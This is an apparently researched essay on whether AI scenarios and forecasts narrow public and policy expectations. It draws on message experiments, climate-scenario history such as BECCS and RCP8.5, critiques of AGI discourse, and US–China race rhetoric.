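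*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The researchers asked about the risk from AI, people's confidence in their views and how much priority the risk deserved. They had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are not typical of the public. People who have just heard a persuasive speaker may also give the answer that seems expected, or change their minds again a week later.

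### Telling people that a problem is unavoidable

The closest test of a fatalistic message is about bias in AI rather than AI's future progress. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked about 500 US adults with management experience to judge two algorithms, one for hiring and one for lending. Both produced unequal results. For instance, 71 per cent of the people the hiring software recommended for technical jobs were men.

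Between the two cases, a third of the participants read an op-ed arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. Another third read an op-ed arguing that biased algorithms can still be fairer than human decision-makers. The rest read nothing. Compared with participants who read nothing, readers of the fatalistic op-ed recommended the algorithm 0.28 standard deviations less strongly. Readers of the other op-ed recommended it 0.19 standard deviations more strongly, though this result was less certain. When participants only had to choose whether to adopt the algorithm, the fatalistic op-ed had no significant effect.

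The op-ed did not clearly make people more fatalistic. Cowgill and colleagues also asked participants to imagine that engineers had spent six months trying to make the algorithms fairer, and then to judge them again. People who had read that bias was inescapable expected about as much improvement as people who had read nothing. There is some evidence that the op-ed's readers were warier of the algorithms because they expected more lawsuits and bad publicity.

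This result may not apply to AI scenarios. These managers could avoid the problem by leaving decisions to people rather than the algorithm, but someone who reads that superintelligence is inevitable has no such option and may become resigned to it.

Cowgill and colleagues found that showing participants how the existing human process performed had a larger effect than either op-ed. Participants who saw that this process was even more unequal than the algorithm recommended the algorithm 0.65 standard deviations more strongly than those who did not see the comparison. For other participants the comparison was optional, and some analyses suggest that readers of the fatalistic op-ed were less interested in it, so a fatalistic message may stop people from looking at alternatives.

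A second experiment, also with about 500 people, is relevant to AI forecasts that come with equations. Participants read an expert's report for or against an algorithm. The expert was either a physicist who repeated the points in mathematical notation or a sociologist who made the same points in words alone. The mathematical version of the negative report made people less likely to adopt the algorithm, by 0.21 standard deviations. For positive reports, the regression results imply an increase of only 0.06, which was not significant. A technical presentation may therefore make an argument more influential even when it adds no information, but the effect was inconsistent.

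*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports experiments by the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that studies communication. The Institute surveyed 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, before the UK or the OECD had published AI scenarios. It did not measure fatalism about AI's progress. Its closest questions were whether government, companies and society could reduce bias in AI, and a person could answer yes to all of them and still believe that nobody can stop AI from surpassing humans.

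The FrameWorks Institute also asked people whether AI needs humans to function. Messages describing the people involved at every stage of AI development reduced the belief that AI can function without humans by about 4 to 6 per cent compared with a control group. That belief is related to fatalism, because a technology that ran itself would be harder to steer. But people can understand that humans build AI and still expect competition to keep development going.

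### Feeling close to a future and thinking it likely

A future can feel personally relevant without seeming likely. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening and suggests phrases as the person continues.

They ran one experiment on science funding, with 1,007 adults, and another on satellite security, with 894. In the first, about a third of the participants wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the second, about a third wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The other participants either read a professionally written story on the same topic or used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how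 much more the personalised stories increased closeness and policy support, in standard deviations:

| Topic | Compared with | Closeness | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

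Closeness rose by similar amounts in both experiments, but policy support rose much more for satellite security than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Consistent with this explanation, the personalised stories had almost no effect on the policy views of people already familiar with science funding. If AI stories work the same way, they will influence newcomers more than officials who have followed the subject for years.

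The researchers measured closeness by asking whether people could imagine effects on their own lives and whether the issue felt relevant to them. They did not ask how likely the events were. Someone might vividly imagine losing card payments and navigation after a satellite attack but still think such an attack is unlikely.

Specific details helped some people and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave for both the science story's success and its failure. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, adding a cause made an outcome seem more likely. A long story like *AI 2027* contains many causes that could convince a reader, but its many details could also make that reader doubt it.

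Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) did ask about likelihood in a climate change experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They showed 1,654 US parents two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policy and one without. One group read about both futures in a factual report, a second read AI-written letters from a fictional person living in 2050, and a third read letters that seemed to come from their own child.

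Both kinds of letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. The letters also made the good future seem less likely than the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for letters from a stranger and 0.30 for letters from the reader's child. They had no significant effect on the perceived likelihood of the bad future.

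This result is surprising because Carroll's students thought an election victory was more likely after imagining it. Perhaps the detailed letters reminded parents how much would have to change to reach the good future. A set of AI scenarios with one vivid, hopeful future could likewise make readers want that future more but expect it less.

This result calls for caution, however, because Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and excluded 768 parents who hadn't opened both futures. More parents also seem to have dropped out of the two letter groups, which ended with 515 and 480 parents, compared with 659 in the report group. Parents who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report, which would weaken the randomized comparison.

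### Public reactions to the UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science commissioned a research company called Thinks to discuss all five of its 2023 AI scenarios with members of the public, including the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each. The Office acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Experts it consulted wanted much larger public discussions to inform AI safety rules.

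Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI becomes. They found the risks easy to imagine but the main opportunities harder to grasp and value. The scenarios may have contributed to this, since the Office had deliberately left out any largely benign future. No second group discussed a more balanced set, so it is impossible to know how much of the reaction came from the scenarios and how much from views participants already held.

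The participants also thought government and regulators were responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, even after discussing five troubling futures in which the UK government took no new action. This is mild evidence against the fear that a set of bleak scenarios makes people fatalistic. But people can hold a government responsible for solving a problem without believing it will succeed.

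### Why studies of single messages cannot settle the question

A limited search found no experiment that compared the beliefs of people shown a narrow range of AI futures with those of people shown a wide range. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) examines whether people believe AI can predict their own behaviour. Participants made a choice and judged how often an AI, or a random wheel, would match it. The study did not vary the AI futures that participants read about.

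The following invented results show why the missing comparison matters. Three groups estimate the chance of AGI by 2040 after different readings. The two columns on the right show two ways the experiment could turn out:

| What the group reads | First possible result | Second possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Three scenarios with AGI | 55% | 55% |
| Two scenarios with AGI and one without | 55% | 42% |

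The first result would mean that reading about AGI raised people's estimates however narrow or wide the range of futures was. The second would mean that their estimates rose only because the range left out the future without AGI. A study that compares one message with no message can't distinguish these results, because it has only the first two rows, which are identical in both cases.

A narrow set of scenarios could be harmful even if single messages have small effects. Someone who reads one forecast knows that it is one view among many and can easily think of others. A set of five scenarios from a government looks more like a survey of the possibilities, so readers may be less inclined to look for others. The set could therefore influence readers more than any of its scenarios would alone, but experiments with single forecasts can't test this.

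Researchers would also need to ask separately whether people think anyone could prevent the outcome. The 42-person pilot came closest with a question about a mutual pause between the US and China. But a person who gives a pause a 13 per cent chance may think that the two governments can't agree on one, or that they could but won't.

Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. Even then, an online survey would measure how a few minutes' reading affects the general public, whereas officials may work with the same set of scenarios for months.

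## What climate scenarios show about favoured technologies

Climate policy has a longer record than AI policy of what happens when governments use scenarios. For its 2014 report, the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, considered over 1,000 scenarios for how greenhouse gas emissions could change over time, called emissions pathways. Researchers publish these pathways, so critics can count how many depend on a particular technology. Governments have also had the pathways available when negotiating climate targets, and the older pathways can now be compared with what happened.

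The technology critics mention most often is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take in carbon dioxide (CO₂) as they grow, and a power station then burns them, captures the CO₂ and stores it underground. In principle, this supplies energy while removing CO₂ from the air. BECCS became a standard part of pathways that limit warming to 2°C before anyone had tested it on a large scale.

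### How a cost-minimising model arrives at late removal

Many of these pathways come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine simplified versions of the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Modellers set a climate target, and the program searches for the cheapest way to meet it. Warming depends strongly on the total amount of CO₂ emitted over time, so the target acts as a fixed carbon budget. In simplified form, the program solves this problem:

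Minimise Σ *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, subject to Σ (*E*ₜ − *R*ₜ) ≤ *B*

*C*ₜ is the cost of cutting emissions and removing CO₂ in year *t*, *E*ₜ is the amount emitted, *R*ₜ is the amount removed and *B* is the budget. The discount rate, *r*, gives future costs less weight, partly because economists expect later generations to be richer.

Under this budget, a tonne emitted in 2030 and removed in 2080 cancels out. Suppose that avoiding the tonne in 2030 would cost $100, while removing it in 2080 would cost $300. These are invented numbers, but they show how the discount rate decides which option is cheaper:

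| Discount rate | Cost of the 2080 removal, valued in 2030 | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $182 | Avoid the tonne in 2030 |
| 2% | $111 | Avoid the tonne in 2030 |
| 3% | $68 | Remove it in 2080 |
| 5% | $26 | Remove it in 2080 |

At a 5 per cent discount rate, removal would look cheaper even if it cost $1,100 a tonne in 2080. Modellers could therefore be badly wrong about the price of an untested technology and still get a pathway that relies on it. Real models do not postpone everything, because they also include constraints such as available land and how fast an industry can grow.

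Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, put the remaining carbon budget for a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2015, or about 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. In the models, BECCS often removed up to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, nearly doubling the amount the world could emit.

### What the counts of pathways show

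Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of the 116 pathways most likely to stay below 2°C needed net negative emissions after 2050, meaning that the world would remove more CO₂ than it emitted. But a pathway can use bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and still have positive net emissions. Of the 581 pathways in which BECCS supplied more than 5 per cent of the world's energy, 252 had positive net emissions in 2100.

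Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One* reports that the climate scientist Kevin Anderson examined 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying within 2°C. In 344 of them, the world removed CO₂ on a large scale. In the other 56, emissions peaked in 2010, which had not happened. So by 2015, none of the 400 scenarios was still possible without large-scale removal.

Later pathways for the stricter limit of 1.5°C also relied heavily on BECCS. According to Fuss (2018), BECCS removed a median of about 15 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year in these pathways by 2100, with a range of 3 to 31 billion. The median is about two-fifths of the world's CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2014.

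These counts could mean that the targets require removal, or that modellers had rarely tried to meet them without it. In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Glen Peters noted that very few scenarios had explored how to reach 2°C without removal. Peters had also worked on *Betting on negative emissions*, so at least one of the critics came from within this research.

### How BECCS entered the official pathways

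The IPCC's scenarios of 2000, whose consistency Schweizer and Kriegler later tested, began with social trends and worked forwards to emissions. In 2007, experts planned a new set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which began with an end point for 2100. Each pathway is numbered by its extra heating in that year, in watts per square metre. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how the most ambitious RCP came to include bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS).

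The experts disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 or 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it doubted that the pathway was technically feasible. But several scientists argued that leaving it out would itself be a policy decision, because researchers and governments would not consider that future or the policies that might lead to it.

A committee checked the logic and calculations behind the climate pathway RCP2.6, and four modelling runs reproduced the result. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) was central to all four. The committee accepted the pathway but acknowledged that its assumptions about technology and institutions would be very hard to fulfil. Its review showed that the result was repeatable, but not that anyone could build the technology fast enough.

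The experts widened the range of temperatures by including RCP2.6, but they did not offer several ways of reaching the lowest one. Beck and Mahony argue that technical feasibility had replaced social plausibility as the main test, which made it easier to include a speculative technology.

Beck and Mahony also think that RCP2.6 changed politics. By making it look achievable to limit warming to 2°C, it informed the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below that level. It also brought BECCS into political debate, and may have pushed it ahead of more radical emissions cuts. They call this a "world-making" power, a form of performativity, in which a description affects the thing it describes. But they concede that the link between pathways and political choices is rarely understood.

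### The argument that promised technologies delay action

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson describe BECCS as one of a series of promises. They divide climate policy since 1992 into five phases, during which governments and researchers moved from a general aim of stabilising the climate to targets for percentage cuts, CO₂ concentrations, carbon budgets and finally temperatures. The prominent technologies also changed, from nuclear power to carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants and then BECCS.

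According to McLaren and Markusson, each technology first appeared as a cheaper way to meet a target. It then became unavoidable as other action was delayed, and the expectation of it made the delay easier to accept. They don't claim that anyone intended this. In their most concrete example, companies could keep building fossil-fuel power stations by promising that the stations were ready for carbon capture, while carbon capture got little further than research facilities.

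Delaying emissions cuts can create a need to remove CO₂ later. Suppose the world emits 37 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year and has a budget of 1,200 billion. If emissions start falling in a straight line at once, they can take about 65 years to reach zero. If they stay level for 25 years first, only 275 billion tonnes are left, and emissions must reach zero within the next 15 years. A government that postpones cuts because it expects to remove CO₂ later may then have no other way to meet the target.

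But the same is true of a government that delays for any other reason, such as the cost of cutting emissions or pressure from industry. McLaren and Markusson offer a historical interpretation, mainly with British examples, and don't compare countries that relied on these promises with similar countries that didn't. And emissions were rising long before BECCS became common in the models.

### Whether the pathways reported a need or created one

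The modellers' best reply is that they reported what governments' targets required. Fuss and colleagues say removal appears in pathways because the models search for the lowest cost, not because modellers put it in every pathway by hand. They also point out that some emissions, such as methane from farming, are very hard to eliminate, so the world will probably need some removal to stay below 2°C. They warned in 2014 that widespread BECCS in scenarios might become "a dangerous distraction", which is evidence that they were not promoting it.

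Some evidence for the reply does not depend on economic models. Fuss and colleagues cite a comparison of ten Earth system models, which simulate physical processes such as the uptake of carbon by oceans and forests. These models calculate what emissions are compatible with a given path of CO₂ concentrations. In two-thirds of them, net emissions had to be negative later in the century. This result does not assume any particular way of achieving negative emissions, but it depends partly on the path that researchers choose.

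Modellers can test more directly whether removal technologies are necessary by running the model without them. Fuss and colleagues report that all the pathways without them were substantially more expensive. Beck and Mahony mention a few pathways to 2°C with little or no net removal, which also cost much more. So for 2°C, "required" often meant "required to keep costs down". The case that removal is necessary is stronger for 1.5°C, since almost all models that limited BECCS needed another way to remove CO₂ or a risky technique for reflecting sunlight.

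Evidence about policy is much weaker. To show that the pathways caused delay, researchers would need to find governments that made smaller emissions cuts because they expected carbon removal later. Anderson and Peters observed that removal was almost absent from discussions of climate policy, so ministers probably weren't consciously trading cuts for BECCS. They may have accepted that 2°C was feasible without knowing what the pathways assumed. Beck and Mahony say that modellers' caveats often get lost before the results reach users.

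McLaren and Markusson describe BECCS as still negligible in practice, although modellers had included it in pathways for more than a decade. The evidence suggests that scenarios influenced the targets governments thought possible more than the technologies they built.

### A worst case that became "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the highest of the RCPs, was a legitimate extreme case, but many people presented it as the future the world should expect without climate action.

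In RCP8.5, CO₂ emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers chose the scenario in about 2011 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of baseline scenarios, which assume no additional climate policy. Some other baselines had emissions about as low as those in RCP4.5, a much milder pathway. Writing in *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather and colleagues blame the confusion partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

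The mistake also exaggerates progress. Current policies would lead to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5. But the average baseline scenario had about 3.5°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, so Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of the difference to better policy and technology. Even that figure is uncertain, because nobody can observe the world without those changes.

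In *The Retreat Continues*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, draws the harsher conclusion that tens of thousands of studies based on implausible scenarios need careful reconsideration. He adds that researchers often presented the 4.5 pathways as a success for climate policy, yet current policies and pledges now imply a lower range. A study that measured the benefits of policy as the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 would therefore need a new baseline.

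RCP8.5 is easiest to defend in studies of risk. An engineer who wants to know whether a sea wall would survive extreme warming can use a high-emissions pathway without claiming that it is likely. High warming can also result from lower emissions if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Rice (2026), in *RCP8.5 Update*, points readers to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who regards the scenario's retirement as part of normal updating. Hausfather and colleagues agree with Pielke that none of this justifies calling RCP8.5 business as usual.

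### Solar power grew despite the scenarios

Official energy scenarios have also underestimated solar power. For many years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed annual solar installations levelling off or growing slowly, while actual installations kept rising much faster.

Small differences in assumed growth soon produce large differences in installed capacity. Suppose companies install 10 gigawatts of solar panels in the first year. After ten years, they will have added 100 gigawatts if they install the same amount every year, or about 426 if installations grow by 30 per cent a year.

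The Agency based its main scenarios on policies that governments had adopted or announced, and did not present them as forecasts. Governments later did more, which explains some of the error. Hausfather and colleagues describe how American research in the 1950s and 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment helped make solar power cheap.

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage had a large role in climate pathways but was hardly built, while solar power grew beyond its modest role in energy scenarios. This is good evidence against the idea that official scenarios determine which technology succeeds. Better scenarios might still have persuaded governments and investors to support solar power sooner.

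### What changed in the newest climate scenarios

In 2026, climate researchers published seven new scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment. Hausfather (2026) estimates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that they lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C in the previous generation. The range narrowed at both ends because cheap renewable energy and climate policy made the highest emissions implausible, and years without deep cuts made the lowest unachievable.

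These figures are central estimates, so the range of possible warming is wider. The World Climate Research Programme warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

The researchers also tried to prevent another misunderstanding like the one over RCP8.5. They dropped the baselines that assumed no climate policy. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, state that the new High scenario is not business as usual and that the Medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, is not "most likely". Pielke expects some people to ignore the warning about the High scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities, although they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood and call plausibility a subjective judgement.

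Every scenario that limits warming still includes carbon removal, but the new set makes the choice between early cuts and late removal easier to see. The Very Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios reach similar levels of warming in 2100, 1.6°C and 1.7°C. Emissions fall sooner in the Very Low scenario, and the world removes 655 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2150, compared with 2,360 billion in the Low-to-Negative scenario. The amount stored underground in the latter exceeds a recent estimate of the prudent limit. Different teams produced the two scenarios with different models and social assumptions, so the timing of cuts may not explain the whole difference in removal.

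BECCS is also no longer so dominant. The Low-to-Negative scenario relies heavily on machines that capture CO₂ directly from the air, and about a third of the CO₂ removal in the Low scenario comes from land, including forests.

McLaren and Markusson predicted that modellers would probably have to add sunlight reflection to the next generation of models if politicians kept demanding pathways to 1.5°C or 2°C. The new scenarios don't include it. Their designers accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C for a time, and left sunlight reflection to a separate project. So modellers can respond to a missed target without adding another speculative technology.

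### Which lessons apply to AI

The confusion over RCP8.5 is the closest parallel to the risk of misreading AI scenarios. The UK's AI scenarios exclude new British policy, much as the climate baselines excluded new climate policy, so readers could make the same mistake. Climate researchers took about 15 years to retire RCP8.5, even though its original purpose was documented.

In the better ending of *AI 2027*, humanity survives because a new method of aligning AI works within months, just as the world stays below 2°C in many climate pathways because BECCS, an untested technology, works on a huge scale. Both raise the question of what happens if the technology fails. Climate modellers can answer it by removing BECCS and running the model again, but for an AI story someone has to imagine a new ending.

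AI also has no equivalent of the carbon budget. Governments have agreed on a temperature limit, and physics links that limit to an approximate amount of CO₂, so researchers can investigate whether meeting it requires a particular technology. Governments have not agreed on how capable AI should become or how much risk to accept. As a result, neither critics who say that AI scenarios close off alternatives nor scenario writers defending their range can calculate what a different path would require.

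Climate researchers also have far more scenarios to compare. Counting across over 1,000 climate pathways from a group of well-known models can reveal a dependence on one technology that is hard to see in any single pathway. The main AI exercises offer only a handful of scenarios each and mostly rely on expert judgement, so a similar count would reveal little. But AI scenarios look only a few years ahead, so their mistakes show up sooner. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date for software within months, whereas nobody can yet check how much CO₂ the world will remove in 2080.

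## Whether AI scenarios favour one technological path

Critics say that AI scenarios do more than leave futures out. By leaving them out, they argue, scenario writers help one kind of AI to win. This is a causal claim with four steps:

1. Scenario writers omit some of the ways AI could develop.
2. Readers treat the futures that remain as all there are.
3. Governments, investors and researchers put their money and effort into those futures.
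4. The omitted paths become harder to take, because they lack funding, experts and supportive laws.

The claim is itself a storyline, so the arithmetic that applies to *AI 2027* applies here too. A critic who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent. Evidence for one step is also weak evidence for the next. Climate modellers included carbon removal in most of their ambitious pathways, but hardly anyone built it, so the third step did not happen in that case.

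### The neglected paths

Specialised AI is one path that critics find missing from AI scenarios. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and little else, yet two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A related idea is non-agentic AI, which answers questions or makes predictions but does not act on its own to reach a goal. If such systems could do most of what people want from AI, companies would have less reason to build agents that might escape their control.

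AI could also be an ordinary technology that spreads slowly. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors, and firms may need as long to reorganise around AI, however capable it becomes. China's government seems to think of AI in roughly this way, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

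*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes why some economists also expect slow change. A breakthrough in one industry may achieve little until related industries catch up, and new ideas are getting harder to find. The paper cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a field would need eight times as many researchers after 39 years to keep advancing at the same pace.

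Finally, people could decide not to build some kinds of AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised groups, defends a right to refuse harmful technology even when it is technically feasible.

The main scenario sets partly cover these paths. The OECD describes narrow tools, and AI spreads slowly in the UK's Slow Burn scenario. But in both cases AI progress has disappointed. Neither set describes a society that could build powerful general-purpose AI but prefers specialised systems.

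### What a close reading can show

The critics' main evidence comes from close readings of texts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. It uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how an author's wording and omissions make something seem natural.

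Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path's destination is set before anyone decides to take it. Altman also sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the rival approaches and the investors who chose between them.

Barkett finds four features in both essays. The writers distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. They present AGI as the next stage of history. They mention risks but don't change their conclusions to reflect them, and they describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs. Neither essay includes futures in which AI develops at another pace or under different institutions.

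Most of these observations hold up when checked against the essays. But two essays by company leaders are a small sample, and Barkett sometimes reads too much into them. Amodei remarks that humanity was already heading towards democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett treats this as a claim about destiny, but it is about political values, and Amodei declines to call even those inevitable.

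Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare texts from three rival camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to develop AI as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). For each text, they ask what future the author wants, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and whether people can still change AI's direction. They conclude that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

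The word "unless" weakens this conclusion. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless the patient takes antibiotics is not a fatalist. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development and DAIR wants communities to help direct research, so both think people can change the outcome. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, almost any urgent warning would count as deterministic. Their argument that each camp dismisses the other camps' remedies is more convincing.

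A third critique is about what happens within a scenario. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines stories of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He objects that in the two versions he examines closely, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes the problem worse. In such a story, job losses might reduce workers' influence, but they would not lead workers to form a party that restricts AI.

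Jedlička thinks such stories put technical momentum before social choice. He points to English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a revolt might fail because governments would have AI-enhanced security forces. So Jedlička has identified a kind of event that these scenarios neglect, but he hasn't shown that it would change how they end.

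None of the three critiques measured what readers believed. Barkett acknowledges that he studied how the essays were written, not how audiences received them, yet his statement that they "narrow what is imaginable" is a claim about audiences. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers.

Most of the available experiments found that AI forecasts and stories changed beliefs only a little, and none compared a narrow range of futures with a wide one. Readers can also notice that a story is deterministic without accepting it. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* as continuing "inexorably", but calls the scenario "speculative science fiction".

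### How an expectation can help to fulfil itself

An expectation can affect events even if the evidence for it is poor. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

Moore's law is the usual example from technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a schedule. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps so that suppliers of equipment and materials would know years ahead what the next chips would require. Each company expected its rivals to keep up, so it had a strong reason to pay for the next doubling.

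Doubling chip density became steadily more expensive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in a 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite, found that a doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the doubling had been a natural property of chips, it would not have needed ever more people to keep it going. But expectations could not sustain every trend. Chipmakers also expected processor speeds to keep rising, but the rise slowed in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot.

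Fisher and Severini apply similar reasoning to AGI. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman AI would be so advantageous that people would do anything to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible for investment, because a company that expects AGI soon will spend more on it. But as with processor speeds, belief cannot make AGI possible if current methods have a limit that nobody knows how to overcome.

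In at least one documented case, investment followed a published account of AI's future. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. According to Transformer, he then launched a hedge fund of the same name, which now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres, and those companies had other reasons to spend, such as customer demand.

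For the fourth step, critics need to show that early choices are hard to reverse. Jedlička compares AI to railways. In 1846 the British Parliament set a standard distance between the rails, and after that a company that wanted a different distance had to build a line other companies' trains could not use. AI seems less rigid so far. A data centre built for general-purpose models can also train a specialised one. Laws can change quickly too. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that set a reporting threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the threshold for equating scale with danger.

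Skills and habits may be harder to change than buildings or laws. If nearly all young researchers learn to work on large language models, a government that later wants another approach will struggle to find people who understand it.

### Talk of a race with China

The claim that the US must beat China to advanced AI gives people a reason to speed up even if they do not believe AGI is inevitable. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a real race from the risks of describing AI development as one. The dangers it considers include developers cutting corners on safety and a greater likelihood of conflict.

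American companies have often used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put the country behind China. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples of officials making the same argument, including Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

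Talk of an AI race may also favour one technology over another. People need a way to tell who is ahead, and a model's size is easier to compare than its usefulness to a hospital. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, warned that the idea of a race leads people to value "raw scale" and neglect other signs of progress. Some prominent Chinese scientists see a different path to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both argue that AI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

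However, Transformer's history of race rhetoric also shows that the rhetoric has been used to support opposite policies, so it cannot be the only cause of either. Under Biden, officials cited the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the chipmaker Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks cited it to argue for selling American technology more widely. The rhetoric has been used more consistently on regulation, with politicians and companies citing the race to demand fewer rules.

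Whether race talk can cause a race depends on what countries want. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other one does. In that case talk makes little difference, because both countries would race anyway. But suppose that each country's favourite outcome is for both to hold back, because uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone. These invented numbers show how much one country values each outcome:

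| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If the country believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 80 per cent will hold back. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuade it the chance is only 50 per cent, it will race, and its rival will then have good reason to race too.

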